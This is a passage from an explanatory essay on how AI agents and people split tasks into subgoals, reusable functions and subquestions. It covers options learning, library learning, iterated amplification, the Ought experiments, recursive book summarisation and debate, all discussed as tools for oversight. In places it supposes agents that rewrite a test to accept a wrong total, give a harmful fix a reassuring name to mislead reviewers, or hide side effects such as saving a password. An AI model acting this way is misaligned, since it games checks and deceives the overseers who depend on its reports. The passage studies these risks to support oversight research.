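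The agent learned one option that circles the rooms clockwise and one that circles them anticlockwise. Both stop at the entrances to rooms, much like two options the researchers had designed by hand. In the best runs, planning for 16 goals the agent had not trained on took about as few operations with the learned options as with the hand-designed ones.

But the two sets of options were not identical. A learned option sometimes went around the edges and corners of a room it entered before moving on. Most of the training goals were in the corners, so this detour let the agent reach them without making another decision. Wan and Sutton also describe a two-room map on which the best place to stop is one square beyond the doorway. An agent that stops in the doorway has to make an extra decision, which is always to move forward. A person would probably call both options "go to the next room", but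 only one of them would be finished at a check placed exactly in the doorway.

Agents that learn options for exploration may choose quite different places. Marlos Machado and colleagues introduced eigenoptions for this purpose in 2017. The method gives each square a number so that neighbouring squares have similar numbers but the numbers across the whole map spread out as much as possible. In a row of five squares, they would be about 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59 and −0.95. One eigenoption takes the agent to the square with the highest number and another to the square with the lowest, which are the two ends of the row. QCut, the method in the table that splits a map in two, uses a closely related set of numbers but favours places near zero, here the middle square. The subgoals differ because eigenoptions are designed to reach distant places, while QCut is designed to find where the map divides.

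### Subgoals inside a sequence model

Most current AI agents run on sequence models, networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Such a network may form something like options without being given a list of them. Working at Google, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for this in small networks in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained the networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. In one version the expert moved around a grid, and in the other it controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards and no labels for the location the expert was heading to.

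In the grid version, a simple classifier could still read the current subgoal from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The researchers then froze the network and added a second one, a metacontroller, which alters the first network's activations and decides when to change the alteration. They trained it only to improve the predictions while limiting how much information it passed on. It learned to keep each alteration for many steps before switching, and its switches matched the expert's changes of subgoal almost perfectly.

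The learned subtasks also helped with new tasks that had longer sequences, where the network earned a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. Trying out single actions would have succeeded about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Reinforcement learning that chose among the metacontroller's alterations reached a high success rate.

The result depended on freezing the first network. When the researchers trained both networks together, in most settings the metacontroller switched once at the beginning and never again. This is the trivial decomposition that Wan and Sutton describe, in which one option covers the entire task.

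The designers built every task out of subgoals, and the experts pursued those subgoals one at a time, so the network recovered a human-drawn decomposition from behaviour that already followed it. The experiment therefore can't show that networks naturally divide tasks as people do, or where the boundaries would fall in a job such as the pipeline repair, which has no built-in sequence of subgoals. The more useful result for an overseer is that subtask boundaries can be detected in a network's activations, without relying on the agent's own report. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest using metacontrollers to interpret larger models, though they have tested them only in these controlled settings.

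### Different subgoals and different goals

An aligned agent may still divide a task in an unfamiliar way. In Correa and colleagues' model, every planner searches for a short route to the same place, but the best subgoals depend on the search algorithm. The same may be true of the pipeline repair. An engineer finishes the diagnosis before changing any code partly because each failed attempt takes her time and attention. If an agent can edit a copy of the program and rerun it in seconds, deleting some rows to see what happens may be the quickest way to diagnose the problem. Its forty-step loop could serve exactly the same goal as the manager's.

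Familiar subgoals are equally weak evidence of good intentions. A courier who plans to steal a parcel leaves through the same door as an honest one, because the door is on the shortest route to almost everywhere. Similarly, an agent that intends to rewrite the test to accept a wrong total can still find the fault, change some code, run the test and write a report, in that order.

An overseer who treats unfamiliar boundaries as a warning sign will therefore raise false alarms about agents that save effort in different ways than a person does, and may miss a misaligned agent that saves effort in similar ways. A more informative test would be to change which boundaries save effort and see whether the agent's boundaries move. If the corner detours in Wan and Sutton's experiment come from the position of the training goals, retraining the agent with goals near the doorways should eliminate them.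 If an agent kept making a detour after it stopped saving effort, the overseer would have a better reason to ask what else the detour was for.

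## Reusable parts chosen by people and by program-synthesis systems

A subgoal on a map is worth remembering if it saves planning on enough trips. Programmers make a similar choice when they decide which code to turn into functions, because a function saves work only if someone uses it again. Functions are also convenient for studying subtask boundaries, since their inputs and outputs show what crosses the boundary and anyone can run the code inside.

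In program synthesis, a computer writes a program to fit a specification, which is often just a few examples. For example, if the specification shows "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T.", the program should also turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." The system starts with a small set of built-in operations and tries combinations of them until one fits. The number of combinations grows so quickly with program length that this search finds only short programs. Library learning saves useful fragments as functions in a library, so that a program that would be long in the built-in operations becomes short enough to find.

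*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that builds a library of reusable functions in rounds. In each round, it first looks for programs that solve a batch of tasks. It then rewrites those programs in equivalent forms, searches them for repeated fragments, and adds to the library those that most shorten the whole collection. Finally, it trains a neural network on the solved tasks and on random programs built from the library to suggest which functions a new task will need.

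Given tasks about lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned a function that keeps only the items that pass a test. It used that function to build one that finds the largest number in a list, and then one that finds the *n*th largest. With these it could write a sorting program with five function calls. The same program needs 32 calls when written with only the built-in operations, and a brute-force search for it would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

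### Which fragments to keep

The usual rule favours fragments that are large and common. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, call a reusable fragment a helper and define the compression utility of a set of helpers *H* over a set of programs *P* as

$$\mathrm{CU}(H,P) = \sum_{h \in H} |h| \cdot \mathrm{occ}(h,P)$$

where |*h*| is the size of helper *h*, counted in built-in operations and shapes, and occ(*h*, *P*) is the number of programs that contain it. An appearance inside another chosen helper does not count, because the larger helper already provides that saving.

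Suppose a learner has room for one more helper. Helper A has size 4 and appears in three past solutions, so its utility is 4 × 3 = 12. Helper B has size 3 and appears in two, so its utility is 3 × 2 = 6. The learner should save A. But if it predicts six more tasks that use B and none that use A, B's utility rises to 3 × (2 + 6) = 24 while A's stays at 12.

DreamCoder's rule is retrospective, since it counts only the solutions found so far. The prospective version chooses the helpers with the highest expected utility over all solutions, past and future:

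$$H^* = \arg\max_H\, E\big[\mathrm{CU}(H,P^*)\big]$$

where *P*\* is the full set of solutions and *E* averages over what the learner thinks the coming tasks might be.

A more exact calculation also counts the size of the stored helper and of each call to it. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) uses such a measure in Stitch, a tool that finds helpers 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method. If each call counts as 1 and storing a helper adds its full size, A saves 3 × (4 − 1) − 4 = 5. B saves 2 × (3 − 1) − 3 = 1, or 13 with the six future uses. A helper used only once always has a net saving of −1, because it saves one less than its size and storing it adds its full size.

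The code fragment that saves the most space does not have to match any familiar concept. In the three short arithmetic programs that Bowers and colleagues use to illustrate Stitch, the best helper function is "3 plus the product of two numbers", which few programmers would think of as a natural unit.

The choice of reusable parts can also depend on how the programs are written. *BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) starts with three drawing programs that contain 208 symbols in total. A helper that draws a regular polygon of any size reduces the total to 72. Some of the original programs include an unnecessary step that scales a shape by 1. Removing those steps shrinks the programs to 196 symbols, but a method that compares only the text then learns a worse helper, for polygons of a fixed size, and reduces the total only to 81. The paper's tool, babble, gets back to 72 because it accepts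 rules about which programs are equivalent, such as that scaling by 1 changes nothing. Two agents that solve the same tasks correctly could therefore form different libraries just because they write code in different styles.

### The Pattern Builder experiments

Hernandez Cano and colleagues studied how people choose helpers by having them build black-and-white target patterns on a ten-by-ten grid. Participants had six basic shapes, such as a diagonal line and a square outline, and seven operations, such as adding two patterns or reflecting one. They could save any intermediate pattern as a helper, which then appeared as an unnamed thumbnail, and use it on later targets.

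The researchers ran two experiments with different curricula, or sequences of targets. In the first, most targets modify an earlier one, so saving finished targets works well. The sequence begins with a thick cross, then adds a square outline, then inverts the result. The second has four groups of four targets, and the targets in each group share a hidden shape. One target adds another shape to the hidden one, one subtracts a shape from it, one keeps only its overlap with another shape, and one adds a shape to its inverse. The researchers made sure that no target in a group was a shortcut to another, so the best helper is the hidden shape, which a participant has to notice while building something else.

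They recruited 30 people for each experiment. According to the appendix, they excluded four people from the first and five from the second for disengagement, but the results in the main text cover all 30.

| | First curriculum | Second curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 14 | 16 |
| Patterns built correctly | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| Participants' average steps per pattern | 3.93 | 4.51 |
| Average steps without helpers | 8.64 | 9.56 |
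| New helpers per target | 1.16 | 1.30 |

People needed about three to five steps even as the patterns became more complex, and 58 of the 60 saved at least one helper. The step counts exclude failed attempts.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues gave six computer models the same two curricula of targets. One had no library and ran out of computing time about halfway through each curriculum. Another saved only its finished solutions and failed from the ninth target of the second curriculum onwards. A third saved intermediate steps at random and could not solve the last four targets of the first curriculum. The other three finished both curricula. One of these chose helpers by DreamCoder-style compression of past solutions. The other two were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning, that wrote helpers as Python functions, and only one of them was given the history of earlier targets.

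The researchers then scored each library by how well it compressed the solutions to the whole curriculum, including targets still to come. In the first curriculum, people and the DreamCoder-style model both chose helpers that scored close to the best possible in hindsight, and people did better than both versions of GPT-5.2. In the second, people's helpers stayed close to that standard and consistently beat those of all three models.

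This is decent evidence that people do more than compress their past solutions, but only indirect evidence that they plan for future tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not implement a model that predicts the coming targets, so they could not test whether its choices would match people's. People might just like to save shapes that look basic, and in the second curriculum those shapes might happen to be useful later. GPT-5.2 was meant to represent that kind of built-in preference, but its preferences may differ from people's, and the researchers deliberately used the least capable GPT setting that could finish the tasks.

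The scoring also pooled participants by using, for each target, the helpers that the most people had saved. This filters out individual mistakes, so a typical person's library may be worse than the pooled one. The DreamCoder-style model had no such pooling. Ten-by-ten patterns are also very different from a task like the pipeline repair.

If the finding carries over, an overseer should expect a library built from past work to lack some parts that a person would have saved, even if the agent has no bad intent. In the example above, the formula implies that a learner that saves B after only two uses has either chosen badly or expects to need it again. Similarly, if an agent repairing the pipeline writes a general function for editing payment records when the job needs one small correction, a reviewer could reasonably ask what later tasks the function is for.

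### Giving the functions names

Many of DreamCoder's functions are easy to recognise once someone has worked out what they do. After training on 80 simple line drawings, it had a library that included routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and one that repeats any drawing around a centre. For building towers from toy blocks, it learned routines for arches, staircases and bridges, which Ellis and colleagues compare to options in reinforcement learning. It also learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, partly by building a general inverse-square rule that it used for both gravity and electrostatic force.

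Ellis and colleagues describe such libraries as interpretable, but Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out in *LILO* that a reader may need expertise in the subject and in a formal notation for functions to decipher them. Stitch gives readers little help because it only numbers its functions.

LILO adds a documentation step. A language model and a conventional search first generate solutions, and Stitch then extracts the common functions. A language model reads each function's code with a few examples of its use, then writes a name and a short description. For example, Stitch extracted a function labelled fn_42 that matches the letters a, e, i, o and u, and the language model named it `vowel_regex`. Later descriptions could then refer to vowels and consonants.

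Grand and colleagues tested the system on editing text, answering questions about scenes, and drawing. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The version of DreamCoder in the table also used descriptions of the tasks.

| System | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
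| Language model, unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO (named functions and search) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Giving the language model unnamed functions made it worse in all three areas. Naming the functions recovered some of the loss in two areas but none in drawing. The full system has the highest averages, but it beats the language model with search by less than a point in text editing and scenes. It leads by 11 points in drawing, but with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs. The clearest result is that an unfamiliar, unnamed function can confuse a language model, much as it would a human reader.

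Some of the labels were unhelpful or wrong. Two functions in the drawing library draw polygons, but their names describe only a loop of moving and turning. The description of one correctly says that the angle increases on each pass through the loop. The language model then repeated this for another function, where it is unclear which angle it means. It also wrote that the second polygon function doubles a length that actually stays constant. Because the model writes each description with access to the earlier ones, it can reuse a phrase from one function where it doesn't fit. Grand and colleagues think such errors may explain why names did not help with drawing, and suggest adding a verification step.

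### Checking a function against its name

A function's name can misdescribe what the function does, even when the code runs perfectly. Because the function is code, a reviewer can test whether the name is accurate. For `vowel_regex`, the reviewer can run the function on all 26 letters, though people might disagree about whether y should count as a vowel.

The pipeline repair is harder to check. Suppose the agent names the faulty fix described earlier `remove_duplicate_orders`. The fix deletes any order that matches another in customer, price and minute. A reviewer who copies an order and runs the function will see the copy disappear, as the reviewer would expect from the name. To expose the fault, the reviewer has to try two genuine orders from the same customer at the same price in the same minute. The name might make the reviewer less likely to run this test, since it directs attention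 to duplicates.

A function can also do something beyond what its name describes, such as saving a password to a file. A test that checks only the function's output would miss this. The small languages in LILO's experiments allow little of this behaviour, but software agents normally use languages that allow much more of it.

There is some direct evidence that functions help people check programs. *TroVE* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes and reuses Python functions. Six people judged whether the programs for 100 questions about tables were correct. They were 13.0 to 14.3% more accurate when the programs used purpose-built functions than when they used only basic operations. Programs with reusable functions took them 17.5 seconds each on average, 31.4% less than programs without any, but functions written for a single problem increased the checking time by 20.4%.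 A likely reason is that a reviewer has to understand a reusable function only once. The study was small and did not include functions written to mislead reviewers, so it leaves open how well readable functions protect against deception.

Agents may rely on names too. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses subroutines from its library by name, inputs and short description. A separate language model call then carries out the full specification without seeing the agent's history. A misleading name or description could therefore lead the agent to choose the wrong subroutine, as well as lead a reviewer to approve it. Testing these subroutines is also less conclusive than testing ordinary code, because a language model may apply the same specification differently each time.

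Running a program shows what it does, but this helps less if the program is meant to explain another system. Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, used DreamCoder and related methods to write programs that imitate trained game-playing agents. They accepted a program only if it reproduced every action in a short recorded stretch of play, and they read the resulting library as a guide to the concepts the agent had learned. But many different programs can produce the same few moves, and none of theirs covered an agent's whole policy. The test therefore shows that a program matches the agent's recorded behaviour, not that the agent works the same way. Language models' accounts of their own reasoning have a similar problem.

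### Whether systems use their own libraries

Reviewing a library is also less useful if the system hardly uses it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover, a system that uses language models to write formal mathematical proofs and saves lemmas (smaller results that a proof can build on) for later. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had learned, only 1,233 were among the inputs to the final, successful proof attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

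Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found much the same when they ran TroVE on a standard set of mathematics problems. TroVE learned 15 functions, but across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for prime numbers, three times in total. When the researchers stopped TroVE from reusing functions but let it make the same number of attempts, its accuracy improved on three of the four subjects they tested and fell slightly on the fourth. They suggest that the original gains came mainly from making several attempts and taking the most common answer. They acknowledge that mathematics problems may be too varied for reuse to help, so the result doesn't show that these systems could never learn a useful library.

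A follow-up study, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), tested LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini and found no lemma reused word for word, although the system sometimes used a lemma once. LEGO-Prover also used about 6 to 14 times as much computing per attempt as a simpler method, and its advantage disappeared when both had the same computing budget. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) likewise attributes TroVE's gains to extra computing.

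These results weaken the case that checking takes little time, since reviewers in the TroVE study saved time only when functions were reusable. They also mean that a tidy library can mislead an overseer about how a system solves problems. An overseer would do better to log which functions each solution calls and review those first, because most of LEGO-Prover's 20,000 lemmas never appeared in a successful proof attempt.

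Some newer systems do draw on their libraries often. *LAGO* (2026) describes language agents that store reusable options, and 78.8 to 86.4% of the options its worker agents carried out came from the library. *LAGO* warns that this figure measures how often the system retrieves an option and doesn't establish whether the retrieved content helps.

Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, measured the benefit more directly by asking agents to design complete software libraries, then having three less capable models write programs with each library. The score combines the share of tests the programs pass with how simple they are compared with an expert's solution. Programs written with Claude Opus 5.5's libraries scored 48.9, compared with 46.6 for established human-written libraries and 34.4 for no library. Nearly all the gain came from simpler programs,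 since the models passed about 86% of the tests even without a library. The models still often rewrote what a library already provided. In a sample of cases with unnecessary code, the main cause was an inflexible or awkward library 64% of the time and a missing feature 14% of the time.

On 11 of the 15 design tasks, the agents reproduced the main abstractions of the human-written library, probably because they had learned from code that people wrote. For agents like these, the boundaries that people and agents draw may match much more closely than they did in the Pattern Builder experiments.

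That similarity partly depends on the instructions. Orlanski and colleagues also told GPT-6 Astra that only coding agents would use its library, gave it advice on designing for them, and had it test the design with subagents. The share of its function and type names that matched the human-written library fell from 19.4% to 13.4%, while its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4. In a library for command-line programs, chains of small calls became single calls that did a whole task. This makes programs shorter but puts more of the work inside one function, so a reviewer has to trust the function's name or read its code. Orlanski and colleagues tested the libraries with agents but not with human reviewers, so it is unclear whether the redesign made the programs easier or harder for people to check.

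## Questions split up by people: iterated amplification and the Ought experiments

A reviewer can test a function by running it, but has no quick way to test an answer about which of two designs for a city's transport system is better. Evidence about long-term results would take about ten years to arrive, and one person could hardly weigh every consideration alone. Paul Christiano proposed that people divide such questions into smaller ones and that an AI system learn from the combined answers. People would decide how to split every question, at least at first.

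### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the method iterated amplification. A person, *H*, receives a question and asks a model, *X*, several subquestions. A separate copy of the model answers each one, and the person uses the replies to answer the original question. Training then teaches the model to give that final answer directly. In simplified form, each round produces a new model from the old one:

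$$X_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

where Amplify stands for the person working with copies of the current model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns by imitating the combined system.

At first the model answers at random, so the person has to rely on what they already know, and the model learns to copy those simple answers. In later rounds the person can hand over the simple questions and attempt slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer. The person sets the standard for a good answer through what they choose to ask and how they combine the replies, with no outside score. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate those choices and does most of the person's work.

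Christiano and colleagues use the transport question as an example. At the top level, the person asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. One level down, someone divides the cost question into construction, maintenance, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Suppose the answers to those are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Design A | Design B |
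|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Maintenance, each year for 30 years | $50 million | $80 million |
| Total, counting future costs in full | $3.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Total, discounting future costs by 5% a year | $2.77 billion | $2.63 billion |

Design A is cheaper if a dollar in 2050 counts as much as a dollar today, and Design B is cheaper at a discount rate of 5%. If the person at the top level is told only that "Design B costs less", they will weigh cost against usefulness without knowing that someone below has already made a value judgement. They could ask for the discount rate, but only if they realise that it matters. Christiano and colleagues do include time preferences among their subquestions, and hope the model will learn such value judgements along with the facts.

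They tested the method on five computing puzzles rather than on questions like this, with a fixed algorithm in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule rearranges up to 64 items, and the model has to predict where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. The algorithm divides a question about 12 applications into where the item goes after six, and then where an item in that position goes after six more. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the dividing algorithm, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers already knew how to divide every puzzle, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can divide real questions.

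### HCH and its relatives

If every round of training worked perfectly, the model would approach an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit.

The research non-profit Ought studied limited versions of this. It uses the term "factored cognition" for schemes that break reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each. If each of those assistants has 100 of their own, the tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

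Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in 2018. The agent does the whole task in its own way, and people score the result with help from AI systems they have already trained on easier tasks. For the transport question, the agent would write a complete recommendation, and the helpers might check its cost estimate or its forecast of passenger numbers. People still decide how to divide the checking, but they leave the agent to organise the work.

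### Two objections to small pieces

Wei Dai objected that some skills are lost when a task is divided into small pieces, giving translation as an example. A bilingual person translates a paragraph well partly because they have a feel for both languages that they could not write down as rules. If each worker in the tree sees only a phrase, they have to rely on dictionaries and grammar books, and the tree may translate worse than one person would. The trained model can read the whole paragraph at once, but this does not restore the lost skill, because the model learns to imitate the tree's translations, including the bad ones.

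Dai had a similar worry about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Someone who sees only a fragment of a task may be unable to tell whether their answer helps or undermines the person at the top. Christiano ran a contest for objections to his approach, and *Prize for probable problems* lists an award of $5,000 for Dai's post and the discussion around it. Larger pieces would preserve more of the skill but give an overseer more to check at once.

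In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the tree would not be safe just because every worker in it meant well. Suppose each worker lasts one day, which is long enough to learn algebra but not calculus. If a tree of such workers invents a method for training neural networks that depends on second derivatives, it is using an idea that none of them understands. The workers are like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows written rules for replying in Chinese without knowing the language. Just as his taste in food has no effect on what the room orders in a restaurant, the workers' good intentions would have no effect on what the tree does with its invention.

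Replying in the same post, Christiano agrees that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but he thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever answer wins the workers' approval. He plans to start with weak agents that do not optimise in these ways and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He concedes that well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful search without realising it, in which case "we're back to square one". He thinks the disagreement is about how far people can divide thinking, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

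### Ought's experiments with people

By the end of 2018, Ought was running such experiments with people in place of models. In a series called Relay (Ought, 2018), each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in all, and solved four.

That result is poor but hard to interpret. Some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone even with unlimited time, and some left bugs for the next person. The total time was also only about 70 minutes per puzzle. Turns in Relay were timed, so one could end in the middle of an idea.

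In a parallel series, groups of seven to ten people divided up reading-comprehension questions from a US college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. The groups took at least one to two hours on questions that take one person five to ten minutes. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time, but concluded that the time limit made people frantic. It came to prefer limiting how much text passes between pieces, for example to 400 characters in each direction.

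John Wentworth argued in 2022 that the Relay result was predictable, because choosing how to divide a problem is the hard part. Companies divide thinking work every day, and in his experience they do it badly. When a business owner and a lawyer draft a contract together, the owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the pair. Production lines show that people can divide some work well, but oversight that relies on division could fail if even one part of a problem can't be divided well.

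Dai and others replied that a tree of copies differs from a company. Economists blame much of the waste in organisations on conflicting interests, which copies of one person would mostly lack. It is also easier to design an elaborate way of working for one model than to teach it to thousands of employees. Wentworth accepted the point about training but thought the one about interests missed a danger. Even well-meaning workers pass persuasive messages up the tree, so the most persuasive false claim might reach the top of a very large one.

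Wentworth also heard from a Relay participant that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that someone would eventually ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. If this second-hand account is right, dividing the work contributed little to some of the four successes, and a reviewer reading the notes would find failed attempts followed by a solution that was not based on any of them.

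### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019, Ought switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of finished answers, as recursive reward modelling does. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, and that dividing even moderately interesting tasks required enormous trees of subtasks. Checking turned out to require large trees too. In one set-up, similar to a debate, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was giving an honest account of a music review. The judge could send subquestions to other judges. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached an answer.

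A smaller test was more informative. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews and make 24 true and 25 false claims about them. The expert supported each claim, true or false, with subclaims and backed each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review then saw a single step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

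With the best settings, Ought's method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. Judges who saw the main claim with no argument did no better than chance. However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, which weakens the result. In effect, they reject a claim if almost any judge gives any step less than a 23% chance of being true. Under a more ordinary rule, which requires the lower-quartile estimate for every step to exceed 50%, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from about 90% to 60%. The judges disagreed widely, so small changes to the rule had large effects.

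The errors are more instructive than the totals. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review suggests that they are in their twenties, but the clues are scattered and no short quotation contains enough of them. Ought writes the problem as

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6, \qquad P(S \mid q,t) < 0.1$$

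where *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the whole text. A judge who sees only the quotation and reasons perfectly will still give the wrong answer.

Missing evidence caused problems more often. Under the more ordinary rule, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that the argument lacked something it needed. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but it was the film's artistic treatment of history that pleased the reviewer. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was no sentence to quote. Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, which might have caught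 this error.

Some true claims failed for the related reason that no single sentence supported them. For example, a reviewer who liked a film may praise it through two paragraphs of description without ever calling it good. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, but could not tell from its data whether two-level arguments did significantly better than one-level ones.

### Summaries of whole books

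In 2021, OpenAI applied these ideas to GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, far less than a novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a fixed program to cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Each step was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten, so a novel of 100,000 words might shrink to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100.

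People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so they did not need to read the book. At the higher levels, that text consisted of other summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. They describe their method as a kind of iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task, and also as recursive reward modelling, because the lower-level summaries help people judge the higher-level ones.

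Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on just over 15%, but its average was well below that of the human writers. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any single step, because errors accumulated from step to step.

When summarizing *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, the model wrote that someone had asked for a character's hand in marriage. The request was for a dance, but the model lacked the rest of the chapter, which makes this clear. A person at the next level who sees only this summary would reasonably want to keep such an important event. Training rewarded each summary separately and passed no reward between levels, so at best it could produce a recursively optimal policy, like that of the robot that took the nearest exit.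 In a mystery, the best summary of an early chapter on its own may leave out a clue that matters later.

Wu and colleagues also found that different randomly chosen section boundaries produced noticeably different summaries of the same book. They suggest that a learned decomposition might do better than a fixed one, though it might still miss a theme that builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

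The tree did make some errors easy to find. A reader who doubts the marriage proposal can trace it down through the summaries to the original passage. But a reader can't do this for something the summary omits, much as the judges in Ought's experiment had trouble noticing when evidence was missing.

These results come from an earlier generation of models. Around the same time, EleutherAI, a research group, found that GPT-3 solved 66% of simple nested arithmetic problems when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered in one go. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and 2%. Leading models now write out their own steps and can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need people to divide this kind of work. People who have not read the novel may still need the division to check the summary. Ought moved towards practical tools. In 2022 it released software for building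 programs out of many language model calls. *AGISF Week 4* describes how it also built Elicit, a search engine that divides research into subtasks such as those of a literature review. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading laboratory that uses full iterated amplification, or any similar protocol, in production.

### What a leaf can hold

The leaves of a tree are the questions that nobody divides further. If they are only a few hundred characters long, most of the reasoning is in the written exchanges between workers, where an overseer can compare each answer with the answers it rests on. But the agent then can't use abilities that depend on seeing more text at once, such as a translator's feel for a paragraph or a reader's sense that a narrator is being ironic. Larger leaves let the agent use those abilities, but the overseer sees only each leaf's question and answer, not the reasoning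 between them.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how an answer could contain more than was asked for. Suppose a leaf asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running the program shows whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would not add this hidden behavior, but an imitation that merely passes for human might. Christiano did not expect imitation to be perfect. He hoped that a more capable overseer with access to the weaker model's internal workings could detect such side effects, which he considered a further hard problem beyond dividing the work.

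In iterated amplification, the finished model answers questions directly. Christiano and colleagues expect its procedure to differ from the human-drawn decomposition, which is "discarded as an artifact of training". They regard this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But checking every subquestion shows an overseer how the model's training answers were produced, not how the model reaches its own answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore adds a separate safeguard, in which a person working with copies of the model examines the model each time training gives it a new target.

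## Arguments split up by the AI: debate and hidden flaws

When people write the subquestions, the division can only be as good as their understanding of the problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed leaving this division to AI systems that argue with each other. In a recursive debate, the first debater gives an answer and supports it with smaller claims. Its opponent, which may be a copy of the same model, contests one of them. The first debater then supports that claim with still smaller ones, and so on until the dispute is about something a person can judge. Training rewards whichever debater is right about this last step.

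One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the first debater claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It must say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 26. If it correctly gives 15 for the numbers below 50, it has to give 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. The opponent contests the 11, the first debater splits that range in half, and the process repeats. After seven splits, the false claim is about a single number, perhaps that 99 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that last number for factors.

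In debate, the AI chooses the decomposition, but the decomposition has to end in steps that a person can judge. In iterated amplification, by contrast, a model learns to generate the subquestions that people would ask. Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage when good subquestions are too hard for a person to think of.

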